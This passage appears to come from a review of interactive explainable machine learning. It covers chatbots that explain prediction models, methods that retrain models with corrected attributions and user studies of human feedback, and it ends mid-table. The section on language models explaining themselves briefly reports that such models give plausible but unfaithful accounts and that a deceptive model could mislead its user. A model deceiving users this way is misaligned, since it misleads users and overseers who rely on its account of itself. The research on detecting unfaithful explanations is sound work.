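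The 42 participants made decisions at work in fields such as marketing and operations but were not experts in bike rental. All of them saw the same plots. One group could also ask a chatbot for help, and the other could read fixed written answers to common questions. In a learning phase, participants predicted the rentals for 16 cases and received feedback on the accuracy of their own predictions and the model's. They then predicted new cases without feedback, the chatbot or the written answers.

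In these new cases, participants' predictions were off by 99.31 rentals on average, compared with 120.56 for the model. The average error was 100.73 in the chatbot group and 97.87 in the group with written answers, but the difference was not significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this result. But their test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to 15 in favour of the written answers, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The groups also scored about the same on questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

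Participants clearly improved on the model, but the study can't show that the plots were the reason, because every participant had them. The feedback alone might have been enough. Someone who saw that the model's predictions were too high on several windy days could learn to lower them on such days without looking at a plot. Common sense may have helped too, since most people know that strong wind discourages cycling. The model was also easier to beat because half the learning cases came from conditions in which it did badly, and the later cases were similar.

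Participants answered questions about where the model went wrong correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. This suggests that some of them recognised its weak points, but they could have done so from the plots, the feedback or common sense. To separate these causes, Kruschel and colleagues plan a study that varies the plots, the assistance and the feedback independently. Participants in this study compensated for the model's errors in their own predictions but did not change the model.

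### Correcting a reader's conclusions

Xuan and colleagues found that people's misreadings of model explanations often persisted even after a chatbot answered their questions. The nine lay people they interviewed first saw three kinds of explanation one at a time, then saw all three on a dashboard, and finally used an ordinary chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation.

One of the three explanations was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied. All nine interviewees used the slope or shape of a curve to infer how much the feature had contributed to the current score, which the curves do not show. One person then saw a similar ranking in the chart of feature scores and took it as confirmation. Another read the chart but still insisted on using the curves to rank the features.

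Xuan and colleagues therefore designed Explanation Navigator to correct the old conclusion before answering the new question. If the loan officer sees a score of −0.05 for debt and asks whether paying it off would help, the program would proceed as follows.

1. Identify what the officer wants to know, which is the effect of a change.
2. Compare this with a stored description of what the chart can and cannot show.
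3. Tell the officer that a feature score does not show the effect of a change, and explain why.
4. Show the curve for debt, which does.

The developers write the stored descriptions in advance and include common misreadings. Separate software computes the explanations, and a language model interprets the questions and writes the replies.

In the researchers' online experiment, a comparison group saw only an explanation, a second group used a version of the program that stopped after the third step, and a third used the full program. Participants in the two program groups asked at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. If the explanation did not contain the answer to a question, "cannot tell" was counted as correct.

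| Explanation | Does it contain the answer? | Explanation only | Program without step 4 | Full program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Yes | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature scores | No | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | No | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, including those about the curves. Merely answering "cannot tell" more often would have made them do worse on these questions, so they seem to have learned what each explanation contains. Showing a second explanation helped more than the correction alone, perhaps because the contrast made the limits of the original explanation clearer.

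Even after using the full program, participants missed the limits of the feature scores about a third of the time. The experiment did not include an ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that one would do worse comes from the nine interviews. The participants were lay people, and the researchers did not ask them to find a fault. The program would probably help an expert make a better-founded complaint.

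People who explain their own judgements face similar problems, such as questions that rest on false assumptions. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) studied how medical experts and lay people explain judgements in conversation and built a formal model of such dialogues. The model covers questions with false assumptions and questions the system cannot answer. If an officer asked why a high income had counted against an applicant when it had not, a system that followed the model would point out the mistake before going on. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found explanations generated by Berman's method informative and interpreted them correctly, but the workshop did not test the dialogue model.

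### Language models that explain themselves

In the systems described so far, the chatbot explains a separate prediction model, and software can check its statements against that model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand the model itself. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, the model proactively explains itself over several turns and keeps track of what the user knows. This should help the user predict what the model will do.

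The paper's examples are hypothetical. In one, a language model that plays chess better than any human teaches a player one of its own strategic concepts. The model finds out that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and designs puzzles to suit those strengths and weaknesses. To test whether the player has learned the concept, researchers could ask them to predict how the model would apply it to new positions.

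Another aim is to improve the model. A change succeeds if, over many inputs, the changed model's outputs are better on average than the original's by a human standard such as correctness. For instance, a programmer might read in a model's reply that the model understands their code poorly and that adding documentation to its standing instructions could help. The programmer still has to write the documentation and add it. Similarly, telling a chatbot that it is wrong may change its answers for the rest of the conversation, but does not by itself change the model for the next user.

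The main objection is that a fluent account may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a traveller who asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination. The chatbot replies that the traveller had mentioned a child and an interest in the outdoors. Those details may have shaped the recommendation, or the chatbot may have picked them afterwards as a plausible reason, and the traveller cannot tell which.

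Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour, that a deceptive model could mislead its user, and that conversation can miss important behaviour. They think studying a model's internal workings directly may be better for safety-critical uses. They also suggest combining the two methods, with researchers altering parts of the model during the conversation and comparing the model's account with the effects of the change.

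*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on how the conversation unfolds, which makes it hard to reproduce. Two doctors who ask different questions may get different accounts of the same model. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, which people could share and criticise. This would help the doctors compare what they had heard, but the summary could repeat an unfaithful account because the same model would write it.

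Changing the input is a more independent check. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in a question most affect a language model's answers, and whether the model's explanations mention them. It finds plausible but unfaithful explanations, and warns that these can make users overconfident.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence in favour of self-explanations, which helped other language models predict how the explaining model would behave. By the paper's strictest measure, about 7% of explanations from the most capable models tested and about 15% from small ones were highly misleading, meaning that they caused every predicting model to be wrong. Self-explanations can therefore be a good source of hypotheses, but users cannot recognise the misleading ones by reading them and need what-if tests to check them.

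## Training a model on corrected attributions

A slider or a chatbot can convince a doctor that a model relies on a hospital tag, but it doesn't change the model. In the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, an engineer could fix the fault by deleting words. A hospital tag is harder to delete because no single feature represents it. The tag may be in a different place on each X-ray, and the pixels that show it on one may show bone on the next. Instead, a person can draw an annotation mask, which marks the pixels that the model should ignore, and an engineer can train the model to give those pixels low attribution scores.

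Masks carry information that labels lack. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, uses the example of a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The labels give the correct class for each photograph but don't show what makes a bird a waterbird, so a model that relies on water in the background can fit them well. Whether the background is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose, since someone classifying habitats would want the model to use it. A person who knows the purpose has to supply this information.

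### The loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, named this approach explanatory interactive learning. It extends active learning, in which a program chooses unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the loop into four steps. In a hospital, the steps might go as follows.

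1. Select. The program picks an X-ray, at random or because the model is unsure about it.
2. Explain. The program shows a radiologist the model's diagnosis and a saliency map.
3. Obtain feedback. The radiologist corrects the diagnosis or marks highlighted areas that are irrelevant.
4. Revise. The program adds the feedback to the training data and trains the model again.

The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the radiologist's time runs out.

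In CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's algorithm, the radiologist corrects the explanation only when the diagnosis is right and the explanation is wrong. Ordinary active learning can't handle this case, because the radiologist would only confirm the label. If the diagnosis is wrong, the radiologist provides only the correct diagnosis, even if the explanation shows what caused the error.

The selection step can miss the cases that would reveal a shortcut. A model that relies on a tag may be very confident about tagged X-rays, so a program that picks uncertain cases could skip them. The loop also depends on the radiologist noticing the tag, and people often miss a tag they do not expect.

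### A penalty on the wrong features

Suppose a model scores skin photographs for cancer with a weighted sum of two features, a suspicious lesion and a hospital tag. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a score above 0.5 counts as cancer. Every training photograph has both features or neither, so the labels require only that the two weights add up to 1.

| Weight of lesion | Weight of tag | Score with both | Score with lesion only | Score with tag only |
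|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All three models classify every training case correctly. If another hospital puts its tags on the healthy patients' photographs instead, the model with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gets every case wrong. More data from the first hospital would not help, because all three models would fit it equally well. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the training objective, but here the penalty would pull both weights towards 0.5.

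After a doctor marks the tag with a mask, the engineer adds λ × (weight of tag)² to the training error, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The model with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 now has a loss of 0.64λ, while the model with weights of 1 and 0 still has a loss of zero, so training selects the second model.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced this penalty for neural networks. A network has no single weight for the tag, so they penalise the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each masked feature. Their loss is

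L = Σₙ −log p(correct class of n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [ A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k) ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here p(n,k) is the probability the model assigns to class k for example n, and x(n,d) is the value of feature d in that example. The mask A(n,d) is 1 where the model should ignore the feature and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the usual prediction error, and the last is the usual penalty on the model's weights θ. The middle term grows when a small change to a masked feature would change the output.

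The method shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature can have a small gradient when the model is confident. It also leaves the masked features in the data. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting them because people's masks can be imprecise and a feature that is irrelevant in one example may be relevant in another.

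The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Engineers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, using no penalty may appear best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction error and the penalty are of similar size. In their tests, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

They also built a set of small coloured images in which two rules, one about the corners and one about the top middle, always agreed, like the lesion and the tag. The network learned the corner rule every time without masks, but masks over the corners made it learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every batch of training images included masked ones.

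If nobody knows what to mask, the same penalty can produce alternative models. The program trains a model, masks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model that has to rely on other features, and repeats the process. An expert could then compare the models and choose the one with the most sensible explanations, though this step was only proposed. On handwritten digits with a misleading grey square in one corner, the second model was already as accurate as a network trained on ordinary digits.

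### Counterexamples and rewards

CAIPI changes the training data instead of the loss. For each region that the person marks as irrelevant, it makes copies of the image with that region altered and the label unchanged. In the lesion example, one copy with the tag removed is enough. The lesion alone must now score 1, so its weight must be 1 and the tag's weight must be 0.

The program can fill the region with random values, some other chosen value, or the same region from another training image of the same class. The last option would fail in the lesion example because every cancer photograph has a tag. Counterexamples work with any model and any explanation method, while the penalty requires a model whose gradients can be calculated.

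Teso and Kersting tested both approaches on pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner. During training, the shade of the square indicated the type of clothing, but in the test it was random. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or more raised it to 85%, about the same accuracy as with the gradient penalty. The feedback was complete and correct because it came from a program that knew the location of the squares, not from a person.

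HINT, which Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Taking a HINT*, rewards a model for relying on the right regions of an image. They applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. Such a network might answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas, whatever the photograph shows. The masks marking the right regions covered about 6% of the data and came from an earlier project, in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. HINT compares pairs of regions and adds to the loss whenever the network's gradients rank a pair differently from the people's masks.

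A model can rank the right feature first and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose the skin photographs also contain a ruler that always appears with the lesion and the tag, and the model's weights are 0.4 for the lesion and 0.3 each for the tag and ruler. The lesion ranks first, as the doctor wants, but a lesion without the tag and ruler scores only 0.4, so the model misses the cancer.

HINT improved accuracy by 7 percentage points on a test whose common answers differed from those in training. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with useless masks.

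| Regions that HINT rewarded | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1% |
| Regions people had used | 48.2% |
| Regions people had not used | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 48.1% |

The three kinds of mask did not produce significantly different results. All of them lowered the network's accuracy on its training data, from 84.0% to between 71% and 74%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training had weakened the network's memory of common answers, which helps when the common answers change. Without any masks, a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero reached 48.9% accuracy.

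The human masks had some effect on which regions the network used, but the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only about 30% of its correct answers. An expert whose corrections raise a model's accuracy therefore cannot assume that the model learned what they meant. Training with scrambled masks is an easy way to check.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues made this check part of a benchmark. They compared six methods on DecoyMNIST (handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner), DecoyFMNIST (images of clothing with the same kind of square) and ISIC19 (photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside a benign lesion). In the test images, the squares had random shades, and the main test set for ISIC19 left out photographs with patches.

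Besides the gradient penalty, HINT and counterexamples, the study tested penalties on three other measures of a region's importance. Grad-CAM makes a coarse saliency map from a late layer of an image network. Influence functions estimate how a change to a training example would change the model. CDEP splits the model's output into the contribution of a marked region and that of everything else.

| Method | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19 |
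|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Networks trained without the squares scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing, so the gradient penalty removed essentially all the harm the squares caused. HINT did not help on the clothing, perhaps because rewarding the network for using the right region did not stop it from also using the square.

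No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs, but the saliency maps did improve. Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of the masked area that an explanation highlighted. With the Grad-CAM penalty, this share fell from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM's own maps. They regard such a fall as proof that the correction works, but it is weak proof because the training aimed directly at reducing that share.

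Results on a separate test set, in which the benign photographs did have patches, give more reason for doubt. The uncorrected model was 4.6 points more accurate on that set than on the one without patches, and the model trained with the gradient penalty was 6.1 points more accurate. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the models still used the patches to some extent, though photographs with patches may be easier for other reasons. The maps from a corrected model also showed it relying on dark corners, a possible shortcut that nobody had masked. Removing one shortcut can leave a model with another, though in this case the correction also helped to reveal it.

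The choice of explanation method matters when checking a correction. The next table shows what share of the grey square each method highlighted on the digits.

| Training | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |

Each penalty nearly erased the square from the kind of explanation used in training, but only partly erased it from the others. An expert who checked the first correction with gradients would see a perfect result, while one who used LIME might think it had largely failed. The accuracy figures support the gradient result, since random squares no longer misled the model. On the skin photographs, however, clean maps did not guarantee that the correction had worked. A better check is to alter the square or the patch and see whether the output changes.

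### The quantity and quality of feedback

The gradient penalty needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the squares. Counterexamples needed considerably more. Most of the methods also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut, which is the usual situation when an expert reports a fault. CDEP and the influence function penalty failed in that test.

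Friedrich and colleagues then varied the quality of the masks. Incomplete masks covered half of each square, and arbitrary masks covered a small area containing neither the square nor the digit. The table shows the change in accuracy on DecoyMNIST, in percentage points.

| Method | Arbitrary masks | Incomplete masks | Correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
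| Influence function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

Most methods worked well with incomplete masks. Counterexamples did not, because when only half of a square is randomised, the model can still use the other half to predict the label. An expert who roughly outlines a hospital tag may therefore get good results with a penalty but poor results with counterexamples.

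On the clothing data, CDEP gained 12.2 points from arbitrary masks and 18.4 from correct ones. As with HINT on the question-answering task, most of the improvement did not come from the content of the feedback. The researchers rightly call this worrying, because a doctor who marked the wrong area would see accuracy rise and conclude that the mark was right.

All the feedback in this benchmark was simulated. The researchers generated the masks from the known positions of the squares and patches, so nobody had to look at an explanation, notice a fault or decide what was irrelevant. The results show what a training method can do with a given mask, but not whether a dermatologist would produce that mask.

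For the digits and clothing, the researchers chose each method's penalty strength by measuring the model's accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer worked. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000. A hospital that has just discovered a shortcut may have no such images, and a badly chosen strength could make the correction fail or wreck the model.

### A plant scientist's correction

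A domain expert did take part in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), a study on detecting Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease, in sugar beet. The team cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and took 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. A neural network classified the images with a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves).

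This performance was suspiciously good, since about half the infected samples had no visible spots. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps and grouped them by similarity to get an overview of the model's behaviour across many samples. The network used large areas of the leaf to classify healthy samples, but used the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

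A plant physiologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the network should never base a prediction on the background. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a penalty on the gradients underlying Grad-CAM. The corrected network used the leaf, and often the disease spots.

They had no images without the misleading agar, so they tested the networks on images in which they had replaced everything outside the leaf with a uniform background. For the background, they used the average values of either the non-leaf areas or the whole image.

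| Background in the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the whole-image average, the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one was still right 82% of the time. This is good evidence that the expert's judgement changed the model's behaviour and not only its maps. But a network that ignored the background completely would have scored 95% in every row, so the corrected network must still have depended on the background somewhat, although its maps suggested otherwise.

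The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images made from the same data. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network kept using the background at every penalty strength the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000. The corrected hyperspectral network had relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images lack. Because a mask can discourage a model from using the agar but can't add information about the leaf, an expert in this position needs better measurements more than better feedback.

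The expert's task was unusually easy because the fault had the same form in every image, one short rule covered it, and the leaf's boundary was clear. The expert also did not have to identify the right evidence, which would have been hard for infected leaves without visible spots. This is a practical reason to penalize wrong evidence rather than reward right evidence. The researchers simulated the rest of the interaction by applying the rule to the whole dataset, so the study does not show how many rounds of feedback an expert would need when each image has a different fault.

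### Hidden dependence and newer methods

A model can satisfy the gradient penalty and still use the shortcut. Suppose t is the brightness of a tag, which is always 0 or 1 in the training images, and the model's output is 3t² − 2t³. The output rises from 0 without a tag to 1 with one, so it depends entirely on the tag. But the slope is 6t(1 − t), which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. The penalty is therefore zero, because it is calculated only from the slope at the training images.

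Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose to penalise the steepest slope anywhere near each training image. Their method, R4, replaces the middle term of the loss with

λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

where m is the mask, ξ is a change to the input of size less than ε, and the symbol ⊙ restricts the change and the slope to the masked features. In the tag example with ε = 0.1, the search would find slopes of up to 0.54 and penalise the model. A model that was flat up to 0.1 and rose only after that would still escape, so ε has to be fairly large.

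Finding the exact maximum isn't feasible for large networks, so R4 samples random changes, follows the gradient to search for a bad one, or calculates an upper limit. Across experiments that included medical images and text, R4 made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods. It worked with masks on only 20% of the training examples, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number.

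Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested directly whether better explanations go with better behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with each item, or a tint over the whole image. The masks marked the clothing. They compared two ways of using them:

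- Constraining the attributions, by penalising scores outside the clothing or by matching the saliency map to the mask.
- Changing the training images, by adding versions that showed only the clothing, or by discouraging confident answers when the clothing was missing.

Constraining the attributions raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly through the versions that showed only the clothing. Tests on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut confirmed that those models relied more on the clothing. The researchers chose the penalty strengths by accuracy on images with random shortcuts, so these gains are probably overstated as well.

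These results are much less favourable to penalties than those of Friedrich and colleagues, where the gradient penalty did slightly better than counterexamples on clothing. The masks may explain some of the difference. Friedrich and colleagues penalised only the small square that misled the model, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues penalised everything outside the clothing. The images and networks also differed, so the two studies do not show which approach is generally better. Dembinsky and colleagues used the plain gradient for their main tests, and R4's stricter penalty might do better.

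Either way, an expert who judged the correction by the saliency maps would have preferred the less effective method. If a mask can separate the shortcut from the object, an engineer should probably try changing the images first.

Another line of work reduces the need for people to draw masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes ALIGN, which learns its masks during training. It did better than versions with fixed masks, including masks from a general-purpose program that outlines objects. But masks learned from the task may preserve its shortcuts. If a hospital tag predicts the diagnosis, the learned masks may include it, so an expert would still have to inspect the result.

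### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, but some started from pretrained models. Dembinsky and colleagues repeated their tests on a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The pattern was the same, but the uncorrected model relied less on the shortcuts, so there was less to gain. Ghitu and colleagues applied R4 to BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Both models are small by current standards, and neither study trained a large language model like those behind today's chatbots.

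One obstacle is training time. Reducing a gradient requires calculating how it changes with each of the model's weights. In the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, this calculation raised the training time on the digits from 96 to 492 seconds, and the influence function penalty took 1,009 seconds. Counterexamples took 178 seconds because they doubled the data. A fivefold increase matters little for a network this quick to train, but it could be prohibitive for one that takes weeks.

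Training on corrected attributions also requires access to the model. A hospital that uses a vendor's model over the internet can collect masks from its radiologists, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Counterexamples are easier to pass on to the vendor because they are ordinary labelled images that need no special training method.

### What a mask cannot express

A mask marks a region for the model to ignore or use, but some faults aren't confined to one region. In the study by Dembinsky and colleagues, the tint covered the clothing as well as the background, so cutting out the background left the shortcut on the clothing. Gains were smaller and less consistent for the tint than for the square. The same problem would arise if one hospital's scanner made all its images slightly darker.

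Masks are also too crude to correct a model that uses the right region in the wrong way. Suppose a dermatologist sees that a model relies on the lesion but judges it by size, when an irregular border matters more. The saliency map correctly highlights the lesion. Masking the lesion would remove the evidence the model needs, and rewarding reliance on the lesion would reinforce what the model already does.

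Tables of named features pose a similar difficulty. Ross and colleagues recall a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given these patients better care, so their recorded outcomes were good. Masking asthma would push its effect towards zero, but a doctor would want the model to treat it as raising the risk. Ross and colleagues suggested that later methods could let people specify the direction of an effect.

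*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys other forms of feedback, including changes to rules, parameters and human-named concepts. With concepts, the dermatologist could refer to the lesion's size or border instead of its location. Friedrich and colleagues give the example of telling a model never to use the shape of a certain object. Marking pixels cannot convey this instruction, because the pixels that show the object's shape also show its colour and texture.

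## What people contribute when asked to correct explanations

Most experiments on annotation masks used simulated feedback. Real people may make mistakes, find the work demanding or change their opinion of the model. Researchers have studied these effects, but nearly always with people who weren't experts in the subject.

### The accuracy of corrections

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each showing one face and a box that supposedly marked the area that had led a program to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to where they thought the face was. Their score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the true face area that their final box covered.

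In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs. The box was exactly right on 24 of them, covered a quarter of the face on eight, and missed the face completely on the other eight. Someone who confirmed every box would therefore have scored 0.65 on average. The table compares that score with the participants' scores.

| Photographs | Participants' score | Score for confirming every box |
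|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Box right | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Box wrong | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Difficult | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Participants repaired much of the error in the wrong boxes, but they also moved boxes that were already right. On the difficult photographs, moving correct boxes did slightly more harm than the repairs did good. The second experiment, with 354 people, gave similar scores of 0.89 for easy photographs and 0.66 for difficult ones. Pesenti and colleagues consider the feedback generally satisfactory, which is fair for the easy photographs, but a training program that accepted every correction to the difficult ones would have gained nothing.

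The program was fictitious, so the corrections changed neither a decision nor a model. The task required no expertise, since anyone can recognise a face, and the difficulty came from blur and a time limit. A radiologist with more time might place a box more accurately, but often has to work out which part of an image should count as evidence. Participants already knew that a correct box always enclosed the face, so the experiments measured how well people carry out a correction once they know what a good explanation looks like.

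### The order in which errors appear

Pesenti and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people's feedback depends on when they see the model's mistakes. Nourani, Roy and colleagues had found signs of a serious problem in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021). In their study, 110 students used a real model, which searches cooking videos for actions and objects, to decide whether kitchen staff followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

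Students who began with rules that the model handled well made more mistakes than those who began with rules that it handled badly, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it did well. About half the students also saw explanations, which did not reduce their mistakes. When students later predicted how the model would classify video frames, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, but those with explanations were more confident.

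*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 153 online workers checked a simulated face detector whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over three rounds. It found no effect of order on trust.

| | Nourani and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Pesenti and colleagues |
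|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose what to inspect | Participants | Researchers | Researchers |
| Could participants correct the output? | No | One group could | Yes |
| When accuracy changed | Within one session | Between rounds | Within a session or between two |
| Main measures | Mistakes, estimates of the model's ability | Trust, estimated accuracy | Quality of corrections, agreement with the model, trust |
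| Effect of order | More mistakes after a good start | None on trust | Small |

In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, the program's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%, depending on the group. For difficult photographs with wrong boxes, participants who saw most of the errors early agreed with the program slightly less (0.19, against 0.24 in the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 1), but they did not report less trust. When accuracy changed between two sessions and participants believed the program had learned in between, the order of the errors had no significant effect on agreement in the second session.

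The researchers conclude that order is not a significant obstacle to explanatory interactive learning. This is convincing for sessions in which people must check every case and can see each error. In the kitchen study, the students decided how much to check, so a good first impression could lead them to check less. The same could happen to a doctor who uses a model during ordinary work and reports faults when they notice them, because the doctor also decides how much to check.

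### Trust after giving feedback

In the 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, every participant reported whether the detector's output was right for each of 90 photographs. One group also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that the detector would learn from this. That group trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy. The researchers suspect that working on errors makes them easier to remember.

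Only the people who corrected boxes believed that the detector was learning, so the comparison could not separate the effects of correcting and believing. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated them by adding two groups, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference. Correcting boxes made people more likely to think the detector had got worse over time, but did not significantly affect their trust or their estimates of its accuracy. According to the abstract, trust fell, but the paper's own test does not support this. Half the groups came from the 2020 study, so this is not an independent replication.

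The paper's other two experiments are closer to correcting an explanation. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that contributed most to each classification. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the class and rated the words, and some also made their own list of the five most relevant words. Neither the 144 online workers nor the 94 computing students trusted the program less after correcting its words.

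Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people feel they are fixing a faulty product when an answer is plainly wrong, but that they are teaching the program their own way of thinking when the answer is partly a matter of opinion. They acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text program gave reasons for its answers.

The researchers had reversed the influence of three words, including "hardware", so that they counted towards history. This could have shown whether participants recognised a planted fault, but the paper reports only their opinions of the program, not the quality of their word lists.

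People's impressions of progress were unreliable in all three experiments. The programs were right 80% of the time in every round, but participants thought that the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. Participants in the 2020 study did notice real changes of 20 percentage points. An expert may therefore notice a large improvement after a correction, but may also perceive improvement when nothing has changed.

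Explanations can also affect the trust of people who only watch a model learn. Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course. The students learned that a small black-and-white image was positive if its two top corners were white. They then followed a program through three training sessions, each with the same five images, labels and answers. The program got the first three images wrong and the last two right. Only the explanations, which highlighted two pixels, differed between sessions.

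| Explanations | Believed it had learned to classify correctly | Believed it had learned the right rule | Wanted to test it on ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Converged on the two corners | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Did not converge | 29% | 12% | 41% |

The explanations made a large difference to the students' trust, even though the program's answers were identical. But there were only 17 students, so 35%, 65% and 12% are six, eleven and two people. All of them knew the right rule in advance, and none made corrections. Their reaction was sensible if the highlighted pixels showed what the program used. But people could place the same trust in a network that had a clean saliency map and still depended on a shortcut, like the corrected sugar beet network.

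### Seeing a poor model's reasons without being able to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback separately in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They asked online workers to imagine sorting their boss's email with a program that labelled each message as hockey or baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Depending on their group, participants could give no feedback, correct the label, or name the three words the program should use.

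The first experiment, with 178 people, used a poor program that had learned from only 16 emails and was right on about 76.5% of test emails. The table shows the share of participants who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the program.

| Feedback allowed | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
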